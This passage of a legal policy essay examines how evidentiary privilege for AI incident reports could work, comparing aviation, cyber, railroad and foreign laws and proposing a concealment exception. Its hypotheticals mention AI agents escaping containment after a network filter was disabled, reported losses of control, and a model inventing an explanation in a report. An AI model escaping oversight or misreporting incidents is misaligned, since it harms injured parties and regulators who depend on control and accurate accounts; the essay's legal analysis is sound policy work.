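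Plaintiffs lose less evidence than the statute's wording suggests. *Definitions*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, distinguishes the board's report, which gives the probable cause, from its investigators' factual reports, which courts can admit. A jury can therefore learn what neutral experts found in the wreckage, but must decide for itself what caused the crash.

The word "used" extends the bar beyond the document itself. In *Olympic Air v. Helicopter Technology*, one side argued that factual information from an NTSB investigation is admissible, but the judge struck the board's report and the parts of an expert's declaration that relied on it, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It*.

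The NTSB rule protects a public body's conclusions, whereas an AI reporting privilege would protect a company's own account. A closer parallel is the rule for railroads, which must report their accidents to the Secretary of Transportation. The U.S. Code's *Reports not evidence in civil actions for damages* bars the use of a railroad's report in a damages suit over a matter the report mentions, but the government can still use the report to penalize the railroad. Under a similar AI rule, the logistics company could not show the root-cause letter to a jury, but the regulator could rely on it to seek its $5 million penalty.

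The railroad rule does not expressly prevent discovery, so if the same rule applied to AI incident reports, the logistics company's lawyers could still read the letter and question the on-call team about the alerts. A bar on discovery would prevent this, but it would put injured people at a much greater disadvantage. The lawyers would have to start from the logs and might spend months questioning the wrong engineers.

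Under CIRCIA, no court, regulator or other authority of the United States, a state or a local government may receive a report in evidence, subject it to discovery or otherwise use it in a proceeding. The same protection covers drafts and other records created for the "sole purpose" of reporting, the test that Representative Moran's AI bill borrows, but all other records remain open to discovery.

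CIRCIA's bar applies no matter who is on trial, unlike the bar in Moran's bill. Under CIRCIA's wording, a company could not offer its own report to prove that it disclosed an incident promptly. This is fair to its opponent, who could not use the report either.

Courts have had little chance to test any of this, because CIRCIA's main reporting duty has not started. Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, reports that the final rule went to the White House for review on October 1 and was still pending on November 10. CISA had already missed an October 2025 deadline to finish it. For now, only federal civilian agencies must report to CISA. Once the rule takes effect, covered companies will have 72 hours to report an incident and 24 hours to report a ransom payment.

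### Limits on regulators

A bar on enforcement prevents regulators from using a report in the most obvious way, and it can also hurt injured people who rely on a public agency because they can't afford a lawsuit. CIRCIA's version is fairly narrow. It stops federal, state, local and tribal governments from regulating or penalizing a company using information they obtained "solely" through its report to CISA. A regulator that learns the same facts from a customer complaint can act on them. The bar also does not apply if a regulator expressly lets companies satisfy its own reporting rules by filing with CISA. And regulators may use reports to develop new cybersecurity rules, so a company could not object, as a developer might under Moran's bill, that the government had used its information to regulate it.

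The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 covers a different kind of information, mainly technical signs of an attack and ways to defend against it. This might include the address of a server that an agent used, but not an explanation of why a team ignored an alert. The act stops governments from using shared data to regulate or penalize a company's "lawful activities" (section 1504 of Title 6 of the U.S. Code). An agency could argue that it may still penalize unlawful ones. The act also prevents lawsuits over the sharing itself, but it has no general bar on using the data as evidence or obtaining it in discovery, so a plaintiff suing over the underlying attack could still ask for it.

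The 2015 act is also close to lapsing. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that it expired at the end of September 2025 and has since been renewed only for short periods, because Senator Rand Paul refuses a long extension without an amendment on free speech. The latest renewal ends on December 11, 2026, according to DiMolfetta's *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (2026). GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) notes that a draft federal AI bill from June would extend the act through fiscal 2035.

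A developer would be unwise to admit fault in a report if the privilege protecting it might expire before someone sues. The 2015 act avoids this problem by continuing to protect anything a company shared before the act expired. An AI statute with an expiry date would need the same clause.

Australia's Cyber Security Act 2024 limits how regulators may use certain information from companies without giving those companies immunity. It covers reports of ransom payments, which larger businesses have had to file since May 2025, and information that companies volunteer to the National Cyber Security Coordinator, the official who leads the government's response to major incidents. Agencies may not use this information to investigate or enforce most civil breaches by the company that supplied it, but they may use it to investigate crimes. The information is also inadmissible against the company in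 most proceedings, though not in prosecutions over false information. A regulator may still obtain the same facts with its own powers. Australian officials call this "limited use" and distinguish it from a safe harbor, which would excuse the breach itself.

American aviation comes nearer to a safe harbor. Pilots, mechanics and others can report safety problems to NASA, the space agency, instead of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses and penalizes them. According to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the agency may still find that someone who reported a problem broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend a license if:

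- the violation was inadvertent
- it involved no crime or accident and did not show that the person was unqualified or incompetent
- the FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years
- the person sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they should have known about it

For AI incidents, excusing a penalty on conditions like these is probably better than forbidding the regulator to use a report, because the public can see what it is giving up and no one has to prove where a piece of evidence came from. The conditions would need to change, since a frontier developer has far more resources than a pilot and may be able to treat an occasional fine as a cost of business. The word "inadvertent" would also cause disputes. If a developer resumed a test after a security alert and an agent escaped again, the developer could call the escape an accident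 even though it had chosen to take the risk.

Aviation also limits how the regulator can use some machine records. Under the Flight Operational Quality Assurance program, airlines collect data from routine flights and send it to the FAA in combined form. According to the US Department of Transportation's summary of the rule, the FAA will not use this data in an enforcement action against the airline or its employees, except for criminal or deliberate acts. AI developers could share monitoring data on the same terms. The aviation bar applies only to the FAA's enforcement actions, so it does not determine which records an injured passenger can obtain.

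### Derivative use

The aviation reporting rule, 14 CFR § 91.25 (*Aviation Safety Reporting Program*), contains the strongest kind of bar. It prevents the FAA from using a report "or information derived therefrom" in an enforcement action. The FAA therefore can't read a pilot's confession, interview the copilot and penalize the pilot based on what the copilot says.

NASA keeps the FAA from learning who filed an aviation safety report. It returns the part of the form that identifies the reporter, keeps no copy, and deletes details that could identify anyone else. This would rarely work for frontier AI, because so few companies train frontier models that a description of the incident would often reveal which one was involved.

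The rule also excludes accidents and crimes entirely. NASA sends reports of accidents to the NTSB and the FAA, and reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, with the names still attached. A similar AI rule would protect a report of an agent that escaped and harmed nobody, but not a report of the Hugging Face attack. A strong bar suits near misses best because nobody has yet suffered a loss. But if OpenAI had reported its 80 losses of control under such a rule, California would later have had to prove a pattern of escapes without those reports or anything derived from them.

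In criminal law, a derivative-use bar can make prosecution very difficult. In *Kastigar v. United States* (1972), the Supreme Court held that if the government compels a witness to testify despite the privilege against self-incrimination, prosecutors must prove that their evidence against the witness came from an independent source. Oliver North, a White House aide, testified to Congress with this protection in 1987 about secret arms sales to Iran. Prosecutors had tried to avoid his televised testimony, but a federal appeals court set aside his convictions in 1990 because prosecution witnesses might have drawn on it. Prosecutors dropped the case the next year.

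An AI developer's report would create the same difficulty inside the company. The engineers who understand an incident would help write the report or read it afterward, and a prosecutor might then have to prove that each engineer's testimony was independent of it. Companies have no constitutional privilege against self-incrimination, so Congress does not have to give them this much protection. A legislature that wants to allow derivative use should state that officials may follow leads from a report but may not offer it as evidence.

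Congress has come close to that in the infrastructure information statute that CISA uses to protect many voluntary reports. The statute bars authorities and third parties from using a good-faith submission "directly" in a civil action, which leaves room for indirect use. It also allows use in criminal investigations and preserves existing privileges (section 673 of Title 6 of the U.S. Code).

| Law | What it protects | Barred from evidence? | Barred from discovery? | Barred from enforcement? | Status in early December 2026 |
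|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTSB rule, 49 U.S.C. 1154(b) | The board's accident reports | In damages suits | No; the board publishes them | No | In force |
| Railroad rule, 49 U.S.C. 20903 | Accident reports that railroads file | In damages suits | Not expressly | No | In force |
| Aviation reporting rule, 14 CFR 91.25 | Reports to NASA and information derived from them | Only in FAA enforcement | No | Yes, by the FAA, except for accidents and crimes | In force |
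| CIRCIA, 6 U.S.C. 681e | Cyber-incident and ransom reports to CISA | Yes, throughout the US | Yes | Yes, if the report is the only source, with exceptions | In force, but the main reporting duty awaits a final rule |
| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 | Technical threat data | No | No | Yes, for lawful activities | Temporary, until December 11 |
| Australia's Cyber Security Act 2024 | Ransom reports and information for the Coordinator | In most proceedings against the company | No express bar, but officials' disclosures are limited | Yes, for most civil breaches | In force |

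### Showing a privileged document to one authority

These bars all protect a report or the information in it. A developer may also hold documents that were already privileged, such as an analysis that security consultants wrote for its lawyers. Selective waiver is the doctrine that a company can show such a document to one authority and still withhold it from everyone else.

The Eighth Circuit accepted the doctrine in *Diversified Industries v. Meredith* (1978). A law firm had investigated allegations that Diversified kept a secret fund to bribe other companies' purchasing agents. The Securities and Exchange Commission subpoenaed the firm's report, and Diversified handed it over. One of those companies then sued and asked for the report. The court held that Diversified had waived its privilege only toward the commission, because a wider waiver might discourage companies from hiring outside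 lawyers to investigate misconduct.

Other federal appeals courts have mostly rejected that reasoning, including the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, in *In re Pacific Pictures* (2012). A lawyer for the heirs of Superman's creators had asked federal prosecutors to investigate the theft of documents from his office and given them copies. The prosecutors promised not to share the documents with outsiders except as the law required. DC Comics then demanded the documents for its litigation over Superman. The court held that giving them to the prosecutors had waived the privilege, despite the promise of confidentiality. It reasoned that selective waiver encourages clients to be candid with the government, but the privilege exists to make them candid with their lawyers.

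In *McKesson HBOC v. Superior Court* (2004), the California Court of Appeal found that a company had waived its privilege by sharing its lawyers' report with federal investigators. But the state's Evidence Code recognizes a waiver only if the holder disclosed the document without coercion, and the same court found no waiver in *Regents v. Superior Court* (2008), where companies had cooperated under pressure from prosecutors. A developer might therefore keep its privilege over an analysis that a statute forced it to hand over, but lose the privilege if it volunteered the same analysis, which would discourage voluntary disclosure.

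Congress has changed the result by statute for banks. Under 12 U.S.C. 1828(x), a bank that gives information to a banking supervisor does not waive any privilege toward anyone else. The statute creates no new privilege, so a document that a shareholder could have obtained before remains available. It also does not stop the supervisor from using what it receives. CIRCIA and the 2015 act (6 U.S.C. 1504) preserve existing privileges too. When Congress adopted general rules on waiver in 2008, it declined to extend selective waiver to everyone who cooperates with a federal investigation.

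English law reaches the banks' result without a statute. In *British Coal v Dennis Rye* (1988), the Court of Appeal held that a company could give privileged documents to the police for a criminal investigation and still withhold them from the defendants in its civil case. *Property Alliance* applied the same approach to documents that RBS had shown to regulators in the United States and Japan on the understanding that it kept its privilege. Enyo Law's *Confidentiality and privilege in a regulatory context* (2015) explains that the privilege survived even though the regulators might have a right or duty to publish what they learned. The privilege would end if the regulators published that information, or if the bank relied on their findings in court, as RBS did.

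Selective waiver harms injured people much less than a new privilege would. The logistics company could not have obtained the consultants' analysis if the developer had never shown it to the regulator. The main objection is that the developer gains a tactical advantage. In *Permian v. United States* (1981), the D.C. Circuit objected to letting a client "pick and choose among his opponents". A developer could use a favorable analysis to talk the regulator out of a penalty, then tell a jury that the regulator had investigated and imposed none. An AI statute could prevent this by combining the banks' rule with the English limit, so that the protection ends if the developer relies on the regulator's conclusions in court.

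### Which courts and people the privilege binds

A federal privilege can bind state courts. In *Pierce County v. Guillen* (2003), a man whose wife had died in a crash wanted a Washington county's records of earlier accidents at the same intersection. The county had applied for federal money to make the intersection safer, and a federal statute barred courts from admitting material collected for that purpose as evidence or ordering its discovery. The US Supreme Court upheld the statute as a regulation of interstate commerce because Congress could reasonably expect the protection to produce more candid discussion of dangerous roads.

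The Court also read the statute narrowly. The county's public works department could withhold accident reports it had collected for its funding application, but the sheriff's office could not withhold its own copies, because it had made them for law enforcement. An AI company may keep its engineers' original logs on the same servers as the copies collected for a report, which is another reason for a statute to expressly protect access to the originals.

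Only Congress can give developers the same protection in every American court. Under Rule 501 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, federal courts apply state privilege law to state-law claims but federal privilege law to federal claims. If California created a reporting privilege and Hugging Face sued OpenAI under a federal computer-crime statute, the judge would not have to honor the privilege.

Congress can't stop a foreign court from using an incident report as evidence. In *The RBS Rights Issue Litigation* (2016), an English judge applied English privilege law to notes of interviews that the bank's lawyers had conducted in the United States, and ordered RBS to produce them. A developer sued in London would probably have to produce an American incident report unless English law also protected it. An American judge would not necessarily order the developer to produce the report for the London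 case, because the statute that lets US courts gather evidence for foreign cases (28 U.S.C. 1782) does not override applicable privileges. Governments could solve this by recognizing one another's reporting privileges. Until they do, careful developers will write every report as if it had only the protection available in the least protective country where someone might sue them.

An AI statute should say expressly how prosecutors may use a report, because the cyber statutes were written on the assumption that the criminal is an outsider. CIRCIA lets federal agencies use a report to investigate or prosecute an offense arising out of the incident, but separately bars the report itself from evidence. In a ransomware case, prosecutors can use leads from the report to find the hackers. If an AI statute repeated the wording, those leads might instead implicate the developer's own staff. A drafter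 who copies CIRCIA could produce this result by accident. It may be the right policy for serious crimes, but developers should know about it before they report.

The engineer who switched off the filter and her employer have different interests. If the statute bars only uses against the developer, the logistics company might sue her and offer the report as evidence. The developer might also waive the privilege and blame her. Company lawyers already warn employees before interviews that attorney-client privilege belongs to the company, and a reporting privilege held only by the company would leave employees in the same position. An engineer who understood this would tell investigators as little as possible.

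The flight-data rule avoids part of the problem by protecting the airline's employees as well as the airline. An AI statute should likewise bar the use of an employee's statements against her, unless she acted deliberately, and prevent the developer from waiving that protection on her behalf. A derivative-use bar is easier to justify for her than for the developer, because she may face prison or lose her career, and the logistics company can still sue the developer.

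### Fairness to people who were not at the table

The privilege takes evidence from people who had no part in the exchange between the developer and the regulator. *Rush & Tompkins* similarly denied the subcontractor access to the settlement letters. But a settlement concession may be a bargaining tactic, while the root-cause letter is probably the best available account of why the logistics company lost its records. The public gains if other developers learn to guard their filters, but the logistics company is left with a weaker case. Injured people already start at a disadvantage because the institution has far more information than they do, as Enyo Law observes of lawsuits that follow regulatory investigations.

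Supporters of a privilege reply that injured people keep all the evidence they would have had without it. They can still demand the logs, alerts and staff messages and question the engineers under oath. *Guillen* supports this reply, because the Supreme Court read the highway statute as leaving plaintiffs the records they could have obtained before the federal program existed. The logistics company loses no evidence if the developer would never have written a candid letter without the privilege.

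The reply works better for voluntary reports than for required ones. If the law already compels a developer to explain an incident, the developer would have written some explanation even without the privilege, and the plaintiff could have used it. The privilege then deprives the plaintiff of that explanation in exchange for a more candid one that only the regulator can use.

It also depends on whether the plaintiff can understand the records. After a plane crash, both sides' experts can examine the wreckage, and neutral investigators publish factual reports that a court can admit. No public body routinely publishes such reports on AI incidents. Suppose the logistics company lost $400,000 and receives 40 million log entries. One shows the agent writing a file to a package cache at 2:14 a.m. The entry is accurate, but it means little to anyone who doesn't know that the cache had a route to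 the internet while the filter was off. The company could use its own AI model to sort the entries in an afternoon, but that wouldn't reveal what an undocumented internal service did. Experts who could work that out might cost more than the claim is worth.

Questioning the developer would help. Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 30(b)(6) lets a party name topics for questioning and requires a company to prepare a witness to testify about what the company knows or can reasonably find out. The logistics company could ask how an agent with access to that cache could reach the internet. The developer's lawyers might object that the witness learned the answer from the privileged investigation. The statute should rule out that objection and require the developer to supply whatever an outside expert needs to read the logs, including system diagrams, definitions of the log fields and access to the model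 version involved.

Shifting the burden of proof is another possible remedy. The EU's new Product Liability Directive requires courts to presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. Only individuals can claim under the directive, so the logistics company could not use it. A similar presumption in a reporting statute would help plaintiffs without releasing any reports, though it could make a developer pay for harm that its agent did not cause.

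The rule on cockpit recordings in section 1154(a) of Title 49 offers a more precise solution. A judge who has reviewed a recording privately may release it to a party if the public transcript does not give that party enough information for a fair trial and the recording is necessary to provide that information. The judge must restrict the recording to people who need it for the case and seal it if it becomes evidence. An AI statute could let a judge release, on the same terms, the parts of a root-cause letter that explain the logs.

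Developers would object that they could never be sure a candid letter would stay private, especially after a complicated incident, when regulators need candor most. The statute can reduce that uncertainty by allowing release of the letter only if the logs still can't be understood with the help of the developer's witnesses and technical documents. A developer that explained its logs properly would then have little reason to fear losing the privilege.

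## Writing the exception for concealment

An exception for concealment applies when a developer has used its report, or its claim to privilege, to deceive someone. This differs from releasing material out of need. A judge might release part of a root-cause letter because nobody can understand the logs without it, even if the developer has done nothing wrong. The exception for concealment must be broad enough to remove protection from dishonest developers but narrow enough that honest developers can still rely on theirs.

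### Five cases

In the example of the disabled network filter and the two closed alerts, the developer's account could lead to a dispute over concealment in five ways.

The simplest form of concealment is a knowing falsehood. Suppose the developer tells the regulator that the filter was on all night, although the manager who approved the report had seen the record showing that it was turned off. This report should lose its protection, because the public gives up evidence in return for accurate information, and the regulator received none.

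A misleading omission can deceive the regulator as well as a false statement can. Suppose the report states that the team "received an alert at 2:20 a.m. and closed it at 2:31". That is true, but the report leaves out the other alert and the fact that nobody investigated either one. Such a report should lose protection too, because otherwise a developer with good lawyers could deceive the regulator without lying and still keep the protection.

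A developer that openly refuses to describe an incident may be breaking the law, but the refusal should not by itself remove protection from what the developer did report. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), a securities case, the US Supreme Court distinguished silence from half-truths by comparing a child who doesn't tell his parents he ate a whole cake with one who tells them he had dessert. Only the second child tells a half-truth. An open refusal is closer to the first child's silence, because the regulator knows what it is missing and can issue a subpoena. California's allegation that OpenAI withheld details of its 80 incidents is mostly about refusal.

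A developer might also file a report only to bring records under privilege. It could attach a security engineer's pre-incident memo warning about the filter to a "supplemental report" that gives the regulator no new information. If attaching a record doesn't change its legal status, the memo stays available to plaintiffs. But a developer could still route a new internal analysis through the reporting process just to keep plaintiffs from reading it. A report that isn't genuinely meant to inform the regulator should lose protection.

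The hardest case is a truthful report that the developer later contradicts in court. For example, the developer reports that a filter was off for nine days, but its witness tells the jury that it was never off. The developer has told the regulator the truth and deceived the court. Removing the report's protection would punish the developer for reporting honestly, but keeping the report secret could let the false testimony succeed. The report should normally stay protected, but the judge needs a limited power to correct the testimony.

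A developer should never lose its protection over an honest early error that it later corrects. It might blame a supplier's software in its 72-hour notice because its engineers believe on the third day that the software was at fault. If they find in the fifth week that a disabled filter was the cause and tell the regulator, the reporting system has worked as intended. A developer that discovers the mistake and leaves it on file is no longer making an honest error, although SB 53 doesn't require a correction.

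### Unambiguous impropriety in English law

English judges have developed an exception for people who abuse settlement talks. It is usually stated as in the Court of Appeal's decision in *Unilever Plc v. Proctor & Gamble Co* (2000). At a without-prejudice meeting in Frankfurt in 1998, Procter & Gamble allegedly threatened to sue Unilever for patent infringement over a laundry tablet. Unilever tried to sue over that threat, and the court refused to let it.

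Lord Justice Robert Walker listed eight situations in which a court may hear what happened in protected talks. A court may hear this evidence to decide whether the parties reached an agreement, whether fraud or misrepresentation should undo it, whether one side relied on a clear statement by the other, and who should pay legal costs when an offer reserved that question. It may also hear the evidence to explain a delay, or to decide whether a claimant acted reasonably in settling with someone else. The list includes a separate privilege for attempts to reconcile married couples.

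The remaining situation, fourth on his list, is the one that matters for concealment. A court may admit the evidence if excluding it would act as a "cloak for perjury, blackmail or other 'unambiguous impropriety'". He took the last two words from a 1992 judgment by Lord Justice Hoffmann, and repeated earlier warnings to use the exception only in the clearest cases. The Court of Appeal held in *Motorola v Hytera* (2021) that the party relying on the exception must establish the impropriety, not merely show a good argument for it.

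The Court of Appeal's *Savings & Investment Bank Ltd (in Liquidation) v Fincken (No 2)* (2003) shows that the exception does little when a truthful admission contradicts an earlier sworn statement. Kenneth Fincken owed a large debt to a failed Isle of Man bank. In 1991 he swore an affidavit listing his only assets as his house and two shotguns worth £2,500. The next year the bank's liquidators agreed to pursue him only for assets he had failed to disclose. At a later without-prejudice meeting, he allegedly admitted owning shares he had left out of the affidavit. The liquidators valued them at £228,785.

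The trial judge let the bank use the admission to add the shares to its claim, but the Court of Appeal held that the exception did not apply. Lord Justice Rix wrote that "[i]t is not an abuse of the privilege to tell the truth", even when the truth contradicts one's case. He accepted that the public has an interest in discouraging perjury. But if the exception covered past perjury, a judge in a civil case would have to debate a serious criminal accusation using the accused's protected statements.

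An earlier judge had taken the opposite view in *Merrill Lynch, Pierce Fenner and Smith Inc v Raffa* (2000), where the defendant had admitted involvement in a fraud during settlement talks. According to a case summary, the judge allowed the admission into evidence because excluding it would have been a cloak for perjury. Rix found no other support for that approach in the cases he reviewed.

In *Williams v Hull* (2009), the High Court applied *Fincken* to a letter between a separated couple. In the letter, Anthony Hull used a formula from an unsigned agreement to calculate his share of their house at 12%. In court he claimed half and denied that they had agreed to the formula. He said he had used it because his former partner led him to believe the unsigned agreement was binding. Mr Justice Arnold could not reject that explanation without hearing Hull questioned, and held that a serious risk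 of perjury was not enough to remove the privilege. Even if Hull's evidence would be false, he had not abused the privilege by writing the letter.

In the Court of Appeal case *Ferster v Ferster* (2016), the protected communication was itself the wrong, because it was a threat. Three brothers owned equal shares in a company, and two of them had made it sue the third. After a failed mediation, the two emailed him through the mediator, raising the price they wanted for their shares. They said that they had discovered further wrongdoing and gave him 48 hours to settle. They warned of criminal charges, prison, the destruction of his reputation and consequences for his partner.

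The trial judge called this attempted blackmail, and the Court of Appeal agreed that it was unambiguously improper. The threats extended to criminal action, Jonathan's family and immediate publicity. The two brothers also wanted a personal payment for an alleged wrong to the company, and they did not connect that wrong to the higher price. It made no difference whether they believed their allegations. In *Swiss Re Corporate Solutions Ltd v H Sommer*, a 2022 judgment on the National Archives website, an employment appeal judge held that an exaggerated accusation may stay protected if it has an arguable basis.

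A knowingly false incident report resembles the Ferster email more than Fincken's admission, because the developer uses the protected communication itself to do wrong. Hoffmann's view of the privilege, in a case that *Unilever* quotes, is another reason to admit such a report. He thought the privilege was meant to stop people from using a statement as an admission, meaning as proof that its content is true. A state that accuses a developer of lying wants to prove only that the developer made the statement.

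Robert Walker was reluctant to limit the privilege to admissions because people in a long meeting can't speak freely if they have to monitor every sentence. That concern is much weaker for a written report that lawyers have spent weeks editing. Negotiators expect some bluffing from each other, whereas a regulator may rely on a report to decide whether to warn other developers. An AI statute should therefore lift the protection in cases of ordinary deception, not only in cases as extreme as blackmail.

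### How four statutes define the exception

Australia has written its settlement privilege and the exceptions into section 131 of the Evidence Act 1995. According to the ALRC's *Exclusion of evidence of settlement negotiations*, the section applies only to civil matters. Three of its exceptions, in subsection (2), are relevant to concealment:

- Paragraph (g) applies if other evidence "is likely to mislead the court" unless the protected communication contradicts or qualifies it.
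- Paragraph (j) applies if someone made the communication "in furtherance of the commission of a fraud or an offence", or of an act that carries a civil penalty.
- Paragraph (k) applies if a party knew, or should have known, that the communication furthered "a deliberate abuse of a power".

Paragraph (j) would cover a false incident report if lying to the regulator were an offense or carried a civil penalty. But the paragraph is not limited to false statements. In the Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Union Standard International Group Pty Ltd* (2023), the regulator alleged that a trading firm's unfair handling of complaints was part of a wider pattern of unconscionable conduct. Justice Wigney held that letters to customers could fall under paragraph (j) if they furthered that pattern, even if no single letter broke the law. On similar reasoning,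 a state might argue that an accurate incident report was unprotected because it was part of a wider scheme to reassure the public.

Another Australian case, *Pihiga v Roche*, is closer to a false report because the protected statements were themselves the alleged deception. The Federal Court of Australia (2011) considered whether a party could sue over misleading conduct in a mediation. vLex's *Misled during mediation?* notes that Justice Lander found two of the section 131 exceptions applied.

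Paragraph (g) deals with the witness who contradicts a report, a problem that English law leaves largely unsolved. Its scope is uncertain, and the Federal Court of Australia had to consider a broad and a narrow construction of it in *Jess v McNiven, in the matter of McNiven* (2021). One side in that case argued that its opponents had stayed silent, and the opponents wanted to use protected letters to show that they hadn't. A very broad construction would let a plaintiff use a protected report whenever it conflicted with the developer's evidence, even if that evidence was correct.

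The Texas Legislature's *Texas Environmental, Health, and Safety Audit Privilege Act* (2017) gives a privilege to companies that voluntarily check their own compliance with environmental and safety laws. A judge may order a company to disclose part of an audit report if "the privilege is asserted for a fraudulent purpose". Because this exception concerns the claim to privilege rather than the content of the report, it covers a developer that files a report only to hide an analysis, but may not cover one that lied in its report and later claimed the privilege in the ordinary way.

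The Texas act also removes protection if an audit reveals a violation and the company does not promptly try to fix it. Under a similar rule, a developer that reported a disabled filter and left it off would lose protection. A legislature that wants this result should put the condition in a separate section, because failing to repair something is not the same as hiding it. Under the act, a company that knowingly claims the privilege for records it had to keep or report by law can also be fined up to $10,000, which would be a trivial amount for a frontier developer.

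The UK has a more precise rule for deferred prosecution agreements, under which a prosecutor suspends charges against a company that accepts certain conditions. *Schedule 17 Deferred prosecution agreements* (2015), part of the Crime and Courts Act 2013, limits how prosecutors may use negotiation material if the talks fail. They may use it to prove an offense of providing "inaccurate, misleading or incomplete" information. They may also use it when prosecuting another offense, but only if the company raises the subject itself and gives evidence inconsistent with the material.

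Those three adjectives are broad, but they do not remove protection from every inaccurate document. Prosecutors still need an offense to prosecute, and they cannot use the material as general evidence of the original crime. For AI reports, this approach would close the gap that Moran's House bill leaves for prosecutions over false reports. It would not help the logistics company, which needs evidence about what happened to its records.

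Hong Kong's exception can apply without dishonesty. The Hong Kong Legislative Council's *Apology Ordinance* (2017) generally keeps apologies out of evidence in civil and regulatory proceedings. An apology can include an admission of fault and a statement of fact, so a root-cause letter that began by expressing regret might qualify. In an "exceptional case", the judge or tribunal may admit a statement of fact if that is "just and equitable". The only example the ordinance gives is a case with no other evidence on an issue.

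Applied to the five cases, the rules would work roughly as follows.

| Rule | Knowing falsehood | Misleading omission | Filing only to gain privilege | Truthful report contradicted in court | Corrected honest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English unambiguous impropriety | Probably unprotected | Unprotected only if the abuse is very clear | No protection, because there is no genuine attempt to settle | Protected | Protected |
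| Australia, section 131(2) | Unprotected if it furthers a fraud, an offense or a civil-penalty breach | Same | Uncertain | Usable if the evidence would otherwise mislead the court | Usually protected |
| Texas audit privilege | Uncertain | Uncertain | Unprotected | Uncertain | Protected if the company promptly tries to fix any violation |
| UK, Schedule 17 | Usable to prosecute the falsehood | Usable to prosecute the omission | No specific rule | Usable in a prosecution if the company raises the subject | Protected unless the error was an offense |
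| Hong Kong, section 8(2) | Facts usable in an exceptional case | Same | Same | Same | Same |

### Narrow and broad wording

The case for a narrow exception is that people are candid only if they can predict what will happen to their words. The US Supreme Court wrote in *Upjohn* that an uncertain privilege is "little better than no privilege at all". An engineer who writes 25 pages about an incident will make mistakes, and if one mistake could remove the report's protection, a plaintiff would hire an expert to find it. If being incomplete were also enough, every 72-hour notice would be vulnerable. Lawyers would then cut reports to the few facts they could prove, and the regulator would lose the detail that the privilege is meant to encourage.

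A broad discretion raises the same concern even if judges rarely use it. Conventus Law (2017) warned that Hong Kong's wording could lead to satellite litigation, meaning side disputes over whether the exception applies. The Hong Kong government also considered *Robinson v Cragg* (2010), in which an Alberta court removed the apology and admission of fault from a letter but allowed the facts stated alongside them into evidence. A critic, Nina Khouri, argued that the letter's writers would probably not have stated those facts if they had expected them to be used as evidence.

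But a very narrow exception does not necessarily give developers more certainty. *Government's response to the list of follow-up actions* (Hong Kong Government, 2017) explains why officials rejected absolute protection for facts in apologies. If the apology were the only evidence, a claimant could lose the constitutional right to a fair hearing, and a court might then strike down the protection. Someone who had apologized relying on that protection could end up with none. Even without a constitutional argument, a judge who is sure that a developer has lied will look hard for a way to admit its report. With a clear exception, developers know in advance when their reports will be admitted.

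A narrow exception also lets companies take advantage of knowledge being divided among their employees. If a report loses protection only when its author lied, managers can choose an author who hasn't heard about the closed alerts. An exception for any inaccurate report would stop this, because nobody would have to prove what the company knew.

The best compromise is for a developer to lose protection only if someone responsible for the report meant to mislead the regulator or did not believe what the report said. It should not matter whether that person made a false statement, told a half-truth or kept the report's author ignorant of the facts. Legislators can punish careless reporting separately with fines, which give developers a reason to check their facts without exposing the whole report to plaintiffs.

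### How much protection a dishonest developer should lose

Suppose a developer reports three escapes in detail, but its logs show that the developer knew of forty. The statute could remove protection from only the false count, from the whole report, or from every report about the same incidents.

Removing protection from only the false passage discourages candor the least. The Texas act similarly releases a portion of an audit. But a plaintiff who receives only the sentence "there were three escapes" learns little, and the developer keeps the rest of its report secret, so it would have little to lose by lying.

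A false passage can also be hard to separate from the text around it. In *Unilever*, the Court of Appeal thought it would be very difficult in practice to pick admissions out of a negotiation, and in *Williams v Hull* the High Court criticized a trial judge for dividing one letter into protected and unprotected parts. Redaction worked in *Ferster* because the threats were clear from a single email and did not depend on the sums. A report that misleads by omission has no false passage to release, because the account is misleading as a whole.

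Removing protection from every related report would go too far, because it would discourage the honest corrections the regulator needs most. A developer that discovered a lie in its first report would have a strong reason not to correct it, since the correction would reveal the lie and remove protection from eight months of later reports.

The exception works best if a lie in a report removes protection from the whole report. That loss is large enough to give managers and lawyers a reason to stop a colleague from lying, and a plaintiff can read the false statement in context. A later, truthful correction stays protected. A developer could otherwise put its lies in a one-page report and its candid analysis in another, so the statute should treat documents filed together, or in answer to the same request, as one report.

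This rule has a drawback for honest employees. If an engineer wrote 20 candid pages before a manager inserted a false count, the logistics company could read all 20. The engineer should keep her own protection, even though her statements are now evidence against her employer.

### A model clause

The following wording is the author's illustration and does not come from any statute or bill.

> **Exception for concealment (author's illustration)**
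>
> (1) An incident report loses its protection if:
>
> (a) a person who wrote, approved or directed it for the developer included a material statement that the person did not believe to be true;
>
> (b) such a person deliberately left out a material fact, or kept it from the report's author, so that the report was misleading; or
>
> (c) the developer did not genuinely intend to inform the authority.
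>
> (2) An honest mistake does not remove protection unless the developer fails to correct it within 14 days of discovering it. An omission does not remove protection if the report clearly identifies what is missing.
>
> (3) The whole report loses protection. Another report loses protection only if it also meets subsection (1) or the developer leaves a mistake in it uncorrected under subsection (2). An employee who took no part in the deception keeps any personal protection.
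>
> (4) If a developer offers evidence in court that it knows is false, the court may admit the parts of a protected report needed to correct that evidence.
>
> (5) A public authority may use a report in a proceeding over whether that report was false or misleading.

"Wrote, approved or directed" identifies whose knowledge counts. Suppose the on-call engineer deletes one of two alerts and tells investigators there was only one. The report is then false, but the developer keeps its protection if nobody who wrote, approved or directed the report knows this. The developer must correct the report once it finds out. "Directed" covers an executive who decides what to leave out without ever seeing the text.

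In the exception, "person" excludes AI models. If a model drafts the report and invents an explanation that the reviewers believe, the developer has made an honest mistake. But if the reviewers pick the mildest of several analyses because it hides a cause they think is likely, they have deliberately left out a material fact.

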